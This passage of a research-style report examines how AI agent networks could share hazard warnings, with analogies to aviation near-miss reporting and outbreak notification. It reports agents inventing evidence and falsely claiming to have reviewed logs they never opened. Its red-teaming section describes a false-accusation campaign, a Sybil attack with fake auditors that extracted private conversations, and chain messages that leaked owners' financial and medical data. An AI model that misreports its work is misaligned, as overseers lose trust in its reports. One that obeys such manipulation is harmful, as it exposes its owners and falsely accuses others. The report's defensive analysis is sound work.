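A second set of trials, with eight runs on each of 24 new graphs, kept the witness groups the same and changed only which agents faced audits. Audits that met the group-by-group condition left 57% of unsafe tasks uncaught. Audits with the same budget that made silence as unprofitable as possible for every combination of agents left 99.6% uncaught. An auditor that checks only whether the team would be better off reporting could therefore use its whole budget with almost no effect.

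Even when the audits met the condition, most runs did not fully recover. The condition guarantees success only when training follows the exact slope of the reward, but the networks had to estimate that slope from samples. At the start, a typical network had an 82% chance of reporting no unsafe tasks in a batch of 512 episodes, which would leave it with no example of the reward for reporting. Training four times as long on a third of the graphs reduced completed unsafe tasks from 51% to 30%. Increasing the audit budget eightfold raised full recoveries from 9 to 44 out of 48.

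The auditor also needs to know which agents witnessed each task. When the researchers gave it the wrong witnesses for 10% of the tasks, the share of unsafe tasks completed under witness groups rose from 51% to 66%.

### How far this is from language-model agents

Each group's network had 385 adjustable numbers, whereas large language models have billions. It received ten numbers describing the situation and made one choice, so it never had to read a message, gather evidence or recognise an unfamiliar kind of unsafe task. Every report stopped the task immediately, and no reporter faced retaliation. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how often language-model agents would report. But the reward formula, not the network's size, causes the trap, so it could also arise if a developer trained copies of a language model on a shared team reward.

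Language models also differ greatly in how willing they are to report before any such training. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of three agents programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. In some teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the team chat that it had cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned this in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the five other models did so in at most 20%. If agents with these habits entered the game with four witnesses per task, the two Claude models' rates of silence would start well below the 0.72 threshold and the other models' rates above it. The comparison is only illustrative, because these agents lost no reward by mentioning the cheating.

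The researchers also told half the teams that a human auditor would review the chat. Of the agents told this, 31.0% reported the cheating, compared with 29.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against audits, because the auditor was reading the chat and not the final reports, and nobody threatened a fine. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message in which its teammate confessed.

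Agents may stay silent more often because they fail to look for problems than because they are unwilling to report them. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had a model review its teammates' code and test logs. One teammate had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change to the tests. Across five leading models, the reviewer reported the deletion in all 186 runs in which it opened the altered log, and in none of the 138 runs in which it didn't.

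In 74% of runs with sixteen teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion, and still made a claim about every log. This happened in 21% of runs with eight teammates and in none with four. The amount of work explains this better than the volunteer's dilemma does. The two models made such claims in 27 of 56 runs with four teammates and sixteen pieces of code to review, but in none of the 16 runs with sixteen teammates and four pieces of code. There was also only one reviewer, so it had nobody else to wait for.

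Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks where a team needed something that was nobody's job. In a closer study of six models, 88 of the 91 failures were runs where the model never noticed the need. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs.

In the game, an agent can't choose what it witnesses, but a real agent can leave a log unopened. If the auditor fines only agents that saw the unsafe task and stayed silent, an agent can avoid the fine by not looking. An operator could instead assign each log to a particular agent and penalise that agent for failing to open it. Records of the agent's tool use would show whether it had opened the log, and because only one agent would be responsible for each log, no agent would have a reason to wait for another to act.

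## False warnings and leaked secrets in agent networks

Agents can also share too readily, by repeating unchecked accusations or by giving strangers information that their operators wanted to keep private. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how researchers provoked both failures in a test on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person.

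The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, all now old. Every few minutes a timer woke each agent, which could then post in a public forum, send private messages, trade goods or pay other agents. Other agents' upvotes and downvotes determined an agent's reputation, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. Reputation therefore measured popularity rather than whether an agent's earlier statements had turned out to be true.

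### A false accusation from a trusted agent

In one test, an attacker tried to turn the network against a particular agent without being seen to take part. The attacker manipulated a second agent, which had a good reputation, into posting that the target was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and comment on it. The upvotes made the post visible to more agents, which took its popularity as a reason to believe it.

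Some agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. In all, 42 agents wrote 299 comments, and the agent that had posted the accusation wrote 108 of them. That agent's owner had neither written nor approved the post, and the attacker's reputation was never at risk.

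Agents that repeat one another can look like independent witnesses. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how one false statement spreads through a group of agents that reuse each other's messages. In each round, an agent picks up the statement from each peer that repeats it with probability β, and an agent that already accepts it drops it with probability δ. If k peers repeat the statement, the chance of picking it up is

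1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

For groups without a central agent, they estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. At these values, an agent that hears the statement from three peers has a 75% chance of accepting it and a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it later. If every agent reads m others, an error that few agents hold will spread whenever βm is greater than δ, which is true here even if each agent reads only one other. The agents in these groups were collaborating on shared tasks and had good reason to build on each other's work, so agents that deal with strangers may be more sceptical.

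Xie and colleagues also built software that traces each statement back through the messages and intervenes when an error starts to spread. It prevented the error from taking over in at least 89% of runs. On Microsoft's platform, similar tracing could have shown that many comments stemmed from one post. It would have been less effective against the invented details, because each one started with the agent that wrote it.

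### Three auditors with one owner

Another attack targeted agents that try to verify what they hear. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only ordinary registration. Each contacted the victim separately about the same fictitious audit and named the other two as sources who could confirm it. A victim that asked them for confirmation received it from the same attacker. This Sybil attack works on an agent that seeks a second opinion but lets the first speaker choose who gives it.

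Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with summaries of its private conversations with five real agents. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. Others refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research gives no figures for how many complied, so these cases show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

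A few agents began to defend the network without specific instructions. One had only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data, but it often posted warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is better evidence than anything from Moltbook that one agent's warning changed what others did. But there was no comparison group, and some agents might have refused anyway.

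The manifesto spread through the same forum and voting system as the false accusation, so agents could not have used votes to tell the two apart. But an agent that followed the manifesto without checking it risked little, because it recommended caution towards everyone. An agent that believed the accusation harmed an innocent target.

### Why more confirmations can be less convincing

In the earlier example, one tool in five is dangerous, and an inspection flags 80% of dangerous tools but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Each independent report of a hazard therefore multiplies the odds that the tool is dangerous by 8.

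Now suppose there is a 1% chance that all the reports come from one party that wants the tool to look dangerous and would send them even if it were safe. The table shows the probability that the tool is dangerous when every report says "hazard".

| Number of reports | All certainly independent | 1% chance of a single author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 89.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 92.2% |
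| 10 | over 99.99% | 74.4% |

Ten unanimous reports that a tool is dangerous are less convincing than three, because perfect agreement among that many starts to suggest a single author. If honest inspectors each have an 80% chance of independently detecting a real danger, all ten will detect it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). But an attacker that can create as many identities as it wants can also choose the most convincing number of reports, or add a few that disagree.

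A simple majority vote is even easier to defeat. If twenty honest agents say that a tool is safe, an attacker needs only twenty-one fake identities to outvote them.

### What each defence would stop

Microsoft Research recommends protecting against Sybil attacks and checking that sources are independent, but it did not test particular methods. One option is to make identities expensive by requiring a deposit for every name, which the exchange keeps if the agent lies. If the exchange always detects the lie, deposits of about $48 each would deter an attacker who stands to gain $1,000 from a false majority of twenty-one names. If it detects only one lie in ten, the deposits have to be about $480 each. Honest operators would have to put up the same money, and many already have little reason to report.

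An exchange could instead ask a trusted registry to vouch for the person or company behind each agent, and count operators rather than agents. This would matter a lot on a network like Moltbook, where a human account had dozens of registered agents on average. Microsoft's platform already linked agents to people, but one person could have several agents. If the platform had displayed each agent's owner, the victims could probably have seen that the three auditors had the same one. But neither deposits nor vouching would have stopped the false accusation, because the agents that spread it were mostly genuine.

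Digital signatures let anyone check who signed a message and whether it has changed since. An agent signs the message with a secret key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how agents adopted signatures on the hidden message board connected with the Hugging Face attack. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, nineteen agents published public keys and sent 429 signed messages in a day. But investigators found one agent that acted on a signature it had never checked.

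A valid signature does not make a message true. The trusted agent on Microsoft's platform could have validly signed its accusation. Signatures help more when they cover evidence, such as a toolmaker's code or a record of what the accused agent did.

The exchange could also give more weight to agents whose earlier reports proved accurate. New names would start with almost no weight, so a thousand of them would add little. If the exchange later established that an accusation was false, the agents that had supported it would lose influence and any that had disputed it would gain some, which is the opposite of how the votes worked on Microsoft's platform.

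Weighting reports by an agent's past accuracy works only if the truth comes out often enough to build a record, and it makes honest newcomers wait before anyone listens to them. An attacker can also build a good record with true reports and then use it to get one self-serving lie believed. If full weight requires twenty confirmed reports, the exchange at least receives twenty true reports first. The exchange should credit only the first report of each hazard, or the attacker could build its record by copying other agents' warnings. An attacker could still manipulate an agent that already has a good record, as happened in the false accusation.

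Only evidence that readers could check themselves would have done much to counter that accusation while it was spreading. Microsoft Research also proposes limiting how quickly and how far messages can travel. The limits would give people time to intervene, but they would slow a true warning about a malicious tool as much as a false one.

### Proof from a shared record

Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a simulated town to test what happens when reports come with proof. In one study, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in the town. The system upheld 36 of 39 reports (92%) when every action left a signed entry in a shared record, compared with 21 of 50 (42%) when reports depended on witnesses.

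Most of the gap was built into the study's design, so it is little evidence of how reliable witnesses are. No agent had to testify. The software decided each witness case by chance, using the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action, which were 30% for a punch and 48.6% for intimidation. With the record, the software upheld every report that matched a crime, and the other three reports matched none.

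The agents' response was not built in. There were 118 crimes with the shared record and 154 with witnesses, and fewer with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But agents with the record were told that a reported crime is "always proven", while those with witnesses were told only that it "may be proven". Being told "always proven" could have reduced crime even if the record had no effect.

Proof also has no effect on crimes that nobody reports. By the researchers' estimate, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the offender's expected loss was about 69 points with the record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain. To cancel the gain, agents would have had to report at least 38% of cases with the record, or 78% with witnesses. In an earlier study, where agents had to go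 to a police station to report, they reported only 4% of crimes with the record and 16% with witnesses.

Penalties had little effect on Anchor, the agent instructed to create conflict. It received 54 of the 57 penalties in the study that allowed reports from anywhere. Across all offenders, the median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

### What happened to agents that reported crimes

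Crimes against agents that had reported others made up 10% to 14% of all crimes in each version of the two studies. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe these crimes as retribution, and Anchor did treat a report as further conflict in its written reasoning. The counts alone are weaker evidence, because each of the nine other agents would have suffered about 11% of Anchor's crimes if it had chosen victims at random. Many reporters were also victims, so Anchor may have kept attacking the same agents as before. Measuring retaliation would require comparing reporters with similar agents that stayed silent.

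The shared record may also make retaliation easier. Filing a report, like other actions, leaves a signed entry. The signature lets others verify the report, but it can also show the offender who filed it.

### A dishonest judge

A central host can do even more harm than a false witness, because it decides which reports count. In the three-organisation study described earlier, the dishonest host upheld all 55 of its own false reports. The researchers had scripted this cheating, so the result shows what a dishonest host can do but not how likely a host is to cheat. An honest host was as effective at preventing crime as the decentralised record.

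With the decentralised record, each organisation checked signed entries on its own computer. A report succeeded only if the organisations other than the accused's found and accepted the entry for the crime. None of the same 55 false reports succeeded. But this rule is also vulnerable to invented organisations, because an offender that secretly controlled a second organisation could use it to deny that the entry existed and block a true report.

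All the agents ran on models from one family, Grok, and had no way to attack the record, which the researchers had designed themselves. Even a secure record covers only actions that pass through it, so it cannot show whether a website outside the town listed false prices or whether a permitted message misleads its readers.

### Secrets in return for help

Honest agents can reveal secrets simply because another agent asks. In one of Microsoft's tests, agents received a message, presented as a game, with a request for private financial data and an instruction to pass the message on. All six agents in the test group complied. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and caused over 100 language model calls, which the agents' owners had to pay for.

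In another test, an attacker told one agent to help a second agent settle in and to report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, obtained the medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact of the second agent's owner, and passed them to the attacker. The second agent never dealt with the attacker, only with a colleague that seemed helpful. Answering every request was the best policy in the sharing game described earlier, but here it leaked the owner's private information.

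Agents may also reveal secrets because they need help. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an experiment in which cheap coding models could ask other agents for help. Each model had a secret token, which works like a password. The models posted the token in 2% of trials on an ordinary help board, and in 15% when other agents would help only in exchange for information. Threatening to replace agents that failed also doubled how often they ran untrusted scripts.

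The experiment was small, so the ratio between the two rates is uncertain. In a hundred trials, for example, 2% would be only two leaks, and one more would reduce the ratio from 7.5 to 5. But the direction of the difference makes sense, because conditional help gives an agent an incentive to reveal information, much as payment gives it an incentive to send warnings. An exchange that gives better service to members that contribute more could create the same incentive to leak if it does not distinguish useful reports from secrets.

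### Leaks in a simulated agent community

Agents also reveal private information when nobody offers anything in return. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated 25 days on a site like Moltbook with 2,533 agents. Each agent had an invented owner and about 97 facts about that person's life. About 2,500 of the 111,000 posts and replies revealed private information. Replies leaked 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked and 1.6% of the time when it had not.

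Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that leakage is socially contagious. But some communities invite personal details, so two replies in the same thread may both leak because of the thread's topic. The leak rate was above 16% in the community for introductions and below 2% in those about agents' memory and tools.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 5.3% of replies appear in communities where 16% of replies leak, the rest appear where 1% leak, and no agent imitates another. The overall rate is then 1.8%, as in the simulation. A leak makes it more likely that the thread is in a leaky community, so the next reply leaks 8.1% of the time, compared with 1.7% after a clean reply. Topic alone could therefore produce a nearly fivefold difference. Imitation may explain the rest, but so may differences between threads in the same community.

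The token experiment is better for finding a cause because it compared ordinary help with conditional help. It also measured a more dangerous kind of leak. Most leaks in the simulated community concerned identity, work, schedules or health. A small language model judged what counted as private, and the researchers treat the leak totals as an upper bound. A hazard exchange would be more like the technical communities, where such personal leaks were rare but where an agent with a broken program might post its passwords.

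Instructions to protect privacy helped some models much more than others. In a second experiment, the researchers placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the site, sometimes with added posts that made disclosure look normal. A privacy instruction reduced the number of messages in which GPT-5 leaked private information from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's total fell only from 2,624 to 2,102.

### What a report has room to reveal

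An operator knows the exact text of its tokens, so ordinary software can block a message that contains one. Personal facts are harder to block because an agent can express them in many ways. An agent could also get a token past the software by disguising or splitting it.

An exchange could limit leaks by accepting only fixed fields, such as a tool's digital fingerprint, its version and a hazard type chosen from a list. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that rules can keep a secret out of a field only if the permitted values cannot express it. A free-text field can contain anything, and in their system every organisation keeps a copy of whatever an agent enters.

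But fixed fields leave no room for the evidence that readers need to check a warning. A sender can attach a few lines from a public tool without revealing anything about its operator, but attaching evidence from the operator's own logs may reveal which systems the operator uses.

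## Protecting those who report: aviation near misses and disease outbreaks

Evidence makes a warning easier to check, but it can also expose whoever sends it. Pilots have long had this problem, because the most useful account of a near miss often includes the pilot's own mistake. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects them by removing their names and limiting their punishment. Countries that report disease outbreaks can't have the same protection, because a warning is of little use without the outbreak's location.

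### A near miss that other airlines never heard about

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. According to *Boeing 727-231*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the plane had reached 7,000 feet when a controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12. The crew misunderstood the clearance and descended to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only nearer the airport. The plane hit a mountain 46 kilometres west of Dulles. All 92 people on board died (Werfelman, 2024).

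Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that the pilots realised their error after landing and reported it to their company's new internal reporting programme, which warned all United pilots. No system existed for passing the warning to other airlines. The underlying confusion was over the phrase "cleared for the approach". The accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, noted that various organisations had seen a problem with the phrase for several years.

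United's pilots had discovered the hazard, reported it and been believed. The warning would have been just as useful to TWA, and United would have lost little by sharing it.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in May 1975 and promised to waive penalties for most people who reported promptly. People in aviation were still wary of giving sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote as director of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, so reporting takes only the time needed to write the report.

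Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" means the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. "Transactional immunity" means a person who reports a violation escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. He thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. The FAA's own programme provides some support for this, because people distrusted it even though it offered to waive penalties, but it ran for less than a year.

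The waiver was controversial, and the FAA narrowed it in July 1979. Reynard argues that keeping the more generous version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules.

### From a pilot's form to an alert

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how NASA handles a report.

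1. Anyone can file one, online or on paper, about an unsafe event or a hazard. Most reports come from pilots, but controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators also send them. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on.
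3. If the report describes a hazard that somebody could fix, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to act, such as an airport or the FAA.
4. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone a reporter to clarify details.
5. NASA sends the identification strip back to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It deletes other identifying details and eventually destroys the original report.
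6. The reports chosen for closer study go into a public database, with the reporter's account and the analysts' coding. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, this is less than 20% of all reports.

The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA doesn't allow them to hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

Under this arrangement, NASA briefly knows who the reporter is, but readers never do. An exchange for AI agents could do the same to limit fake identities without exposing reporters to the kind of retaliation that agents suffered in the simulated town. But because NASA keeps no names, it can't give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved accurate.

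NASA also doesn't check whether reports are true. Reynard explains that analysts may not contact others to confirm or refute an account, and that the system lacks the resources to investigate. This matters less for alerts, because an airport alerted to a confusing sign can go and look at it. For the other reports, NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency cannot confirm the details.

Many airlines also run internal programmes like United's, under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' unions. NASA points out that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps its competitors. Most of these programmes can now share their reports with ASRS, which addresses the failure to share information that preceded the TWA crash.

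### What a pilot gains by reporting

The FAA treats a report to NASA as a sign of a constructive attitude. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been accidental. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Finally, the pilot must show, using the returned strip as proof, that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

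Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake. The penalty is a 60-day suspension, and there is a 10% chance that the FAA will learn of the mistake from someone else, such as a controller. The table shows the average suspension the pilot can expect.

| Arrangement | If the pilot stays silent | If the pilot reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports go to the regulator, with no protection | 6 days | 60 days |
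| Reports are confidential, with no waiver | 6 days | 6 days |
| Reports are confidential, with a waiver | 6 days | 0 days |

Confidentiality removes the reason to stay silent, and the waiver adds a reason to report. But the waiver helps a pilot most when somebody else probably saw the mistake. If the chance of discovery is 80%, reporting saves the pilot an expected 48 days of suspension, and if it is 1%, little more than half a day. The waiver therefore gives pilots the least reason to report hazards that only they noticed, which nobody else can report.

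The FAA acknowledges that some people report mainly to reduce their own blame, but says they are increasingly the exception. Reynard mentions other motives, such as wanting to see a problem fixed. To encourage reporters, NASA used to return each strip with a letter of thanks and the latest issue of its newsletter, *Callback*, which prints extracts from reports. Reynard found that people admitted human error in more than 70% of the reports received in the system's first nineteen years. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, which probably makes people more willing to report.

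### Reports, alerts and changes

ASRS began with about 400 reports a month. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports, 53% of them from airline and air-taxi pilots and 3% from controllers, who also have a separate reporting programme. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports, and has issued more than 8,150 since 1976.

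Alerts were much more common at the start. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, said that the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts in its first three months, about one alert for every eleven reports. NASA received 108 responses to these alerts, and in 70 of them the respondents said action was under way. Many reports may describe the same hazard, or a mistake that no single organisation can correct, so the later fall in the ratio of alerts to reports doesn't show that reports have become less useful.

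Some of the resulting changes are small. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway. Another alert that year led the FAA to correct a chart that gave the wrong direction for a holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait.

NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions during critical parts of a flight. Another is crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and to question one another's decisions. These claims are plausible, but NASA is describing its own achievements, and other evidence also contributed to both changes. Both NASA and Reynard acknowledge that nobody can count the accidents the system prevented.

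### What voluntary reports cannot measure

Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is. Suppose one airport has 1,000 close calls in a year and pilots report 2% of them, while another has 100 and pilots report 30%. Pilots then file 20 reports at the first airport and 30 at the second, even though the first had ten times as many close calls. Similarly, a rise in reports over time could mean more hazards or more willing reporters.

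The FAA says that some people don't report because they have never heard of the system or think the event was too minor, and that motivation differs between groups such as airline pilots and mechanics. Honest reporters can also get details wrong. For example, experienced pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to determine trends, but recommends them for identifying hazards that deserve further study.

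A regulator could make reporting compulsory to get a fuller count. Reynard expects this would produce more reports but worse ones, because people who distrust the system would write as little as they could. He gives no measurements to support this argument, which resembles the case against forcing banks to share their models.

### The warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. NTSB chair Homendy told Congress that, before the collision, several reporting systems contained accounts of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Some described the same problems that investigators later found, including helicopters flying too high and one controller handling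 both planes and helicopters.

The FAA also had tracking data, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Between January 2018 and February 2025, planes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The data could show how often close calls happened, and the written reports could help explain why. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA did not analyse the available data sufficiently or correct the problem in time. The FAA also failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic staff.

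The Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an account of the board's hearing, quotes a speaker as saying that the FAA usually reviewed close calls one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. She also said that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. A confidential channel outside the FAA could protect a controller from such a manager, but it couldn't make the FAA look for a pattern.

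Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) neither monitors nor demands corrective action, because people might stop reporting if they thought it was taking sides. This independence makes reporting safer, but it means another organisation has to act on the reports.

That organisation can also receive too many warnings. Automated alarms warn controllers when two aircraft may collide, and Homendy cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of them are nuisance alarms. In the half hour before the Washington collision, the alarm was audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. She suggests that frequent false alarms can slow controllers' responses to real ones, though this controller responded about six seconds after the final alarm. NASA protects recipients from this problem by screening reports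 and sending one alert for every few hundred it receives.

### When the reporter is a country

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, govern how states report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event could become an international emergency. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. For most others, a state must report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

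The risk of restrictions is therefore one of the reasons a state must report, but it also gives the state a reason to stay silent. In 1994, after India reported plague in the city of Surat, several countries stopped flights or banned Indian goods. The outbreak killed about fifty people, and estimates of India's economic losses exceed a billion dollars.

The regulations are meant to limit such reactions. Countries should base their restrictions on scientific evidence and make them no stricter than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. A country that blocks travellers or goods for more than a day must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider but can't overrule it. The FAA, by contrast, can promise pilots protection because it is the agency that would otherwise punish them.

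Suppose a country would lose 10 units of trade and tourism by honestly reporting an outbreak. If it stays silent and another source reveals the outbreak, it loses 15, because other governments no longer trust it. Silence then loses less on average if the chance of discovery is below two thirds. If other countries paid the reporter 4 units in compensation, reporting would lose it only 6, and the chance of discovery would have to be below 40% for silence to lose less. This calculation leaves out the harm that delay does to the country's own people, which is often the best reason to report.

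The regulations make discovery more likely by letting WHO use information from sources other than governments, such as doctors and news reports, and ask the government concerned to confirm it. Laboratories abroad can also reveal an outbreak if they find the disease in travellers.

### South Africa's report of Omicron

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new Covid-19 variant. The next day, its scientists described the variant publicly, and Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. On 29 November, the United States began barring most travellers from eight southern African countries, although WHO had advised against blanket travel bans.

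South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting new variants. The restrictions also singled out South Africa more than the evidence justified. Dutch health authorities soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had notified WHO. Britain removed all the African countries from its list on 15 December, and the United States lifted its ban on 31 December.

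South Africa lost visitors at the start of its main tourist season, but it is hard to say how much of the loss resulted from reporting the new variant. The variant would have discouraged some travellers anyway, and other countries would probably have imposed restrictions once they discovered it themselves. The travel bans gave those countries a little time to prepare, although the variant was already spreading outside Africa.

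The treatment of South Africa gives other states a reason to delay reporting, but it doesn't show that they do. South Africa kept reporting, and its scientists announced two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5, in April 2022. They may have expected others to find the variants soon, or cared more about their scientific reputation and public health than about tourism.

SARS, a severe lung disease, is stronger evidence of concealment. The first cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China gave WHO an official account only in February 2003, after WHO had asked about rumours of an outbreak. In April, a military doctor revealed that Beijing's hospitals had many more cases than the government admitted, and China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The regulations at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report SARS.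 The current version, which WHO's members adopted in 2005, also covers outbreaks like SARS.

It is harder to measure how often states delay reports today. A report may be late because a government hid an outbreak or because local clinics had no test for the disease, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

### What the 2025 amendments change

Amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", for events that threaten to overwhelm health systems in several countries and require rapid, coordinated action. Each state must name an authority to carry out the regulations, and a new committee of states will oversee how they work in practice. A new financial mechanism is meant to help developing countries pay for surveillance and other preparations. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they don't bind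 it.

The money could lead to earlier reports from countries that lack laboratories or trained staff. It does less for a country that has detected an outbreak and is deciding whether to report it, because the amendments don't compensate states for the trade and tourism they lose by reporting honestly. WHO still can't order other countries to lift their restrictions.

### Who could receive reports about AI agents

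In a commentary for SC Media, a computer-security news site, Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani write that companies running AI agents are also often reluctant to describe incidents that could expose them to legal liability or reveal sensitive information. They suggest anonymous reporting, with ASRS as a model. They also want companies to keep detailed records of what their agents saw and did, including copies of outside web pages, which may later change or disappear.

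Those records would make a report easier to check but harder to anonymise. NASA can remove the pilot's name and flight number from a report without making it useless. An agent's log may still reveal its operator through the systems the agent used, the customers it served or the time of a publicised attack. A receiver could keep the full log for its own analysts and publish only the part that describes the hazard, such as the malicious lines in a tool's code.

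A waiver would also be harder to arrange for operators of AI agents. The FAA controls the penalty that many pilots fear most, the loss of their licence. But an operator may fear lawsuits from customers, and a regulator can't simply promise that customers won't sue. Legal protections for computer-security exchanges address part of this problem.

Reports of near misses would be easier to collect than reports of accidents. Reynard notes that most aviation incidents create no legal liability, because nobody was hurt. Similarly, if an agent reads a password-stealing tool's code and refuses to install it, its operator has suffered no harm and has little to hide. The operator has much more to fear from reporting that the agent installed the tool and lost customers' passwords.

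Kvist-Dattani and Dattani call for a place to share such reports but don't say who should run it. They give insurers a large role because claims show which failures keep happening, and they cite CyberAcuView, through which insurers share data on computer-security losses. They co-founded AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in this. An insurer can also raise an operator's premium after learning of a mistake, so it is a less neutral recipient than NASA. Model developers have the expertise, but a report might reveal a fault in their own product. A government research body with no power to fine operators would be closest to NASA's position, if it had stable funding and didn't pass names to a regulator.

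Such a receiver would have to work much faster than ASRS. Five working days is a reasonable time to review a report about a badly painted taxiway, but thousands of agents could install a malicious tool in that time. Software could initially screen reports in seconds and leave the most serious or doubtful cases to human experts, though attackers could hide instructions to that software in their reports.

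## Fishing boats that share the location of unwanted catch

NASA's system depends on pilots who choose to write a report. In the Bering Sea, off Alaska, fishing boats share warnings based on records of their catch made by someone outside the crew. The boats drag nets for flatfish, cod and pollock, but the nets also bring up halibut, crab and salmon, which they may not sell. This unwanted catch is called bycatch. A private firm, Sea State, pools the records and sends the fleet maps of places to avoid.

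### How a few boats can end everyone's season

Managers limit the total amount of halibut that boats fishing for flatfish may catch. When the boats reach the limit, managers close the fishery, even if plenty of flatfish remain. The fishery for yellowfin sole, the main flatfish, closed early for this reason in 2001, 2002 and 2003. In 2001, boats left more than 20% of the permitted sole uncaught. Halibut and flatfish live in much the same places, so a captain has to know where halibut are gathering to avoid them.

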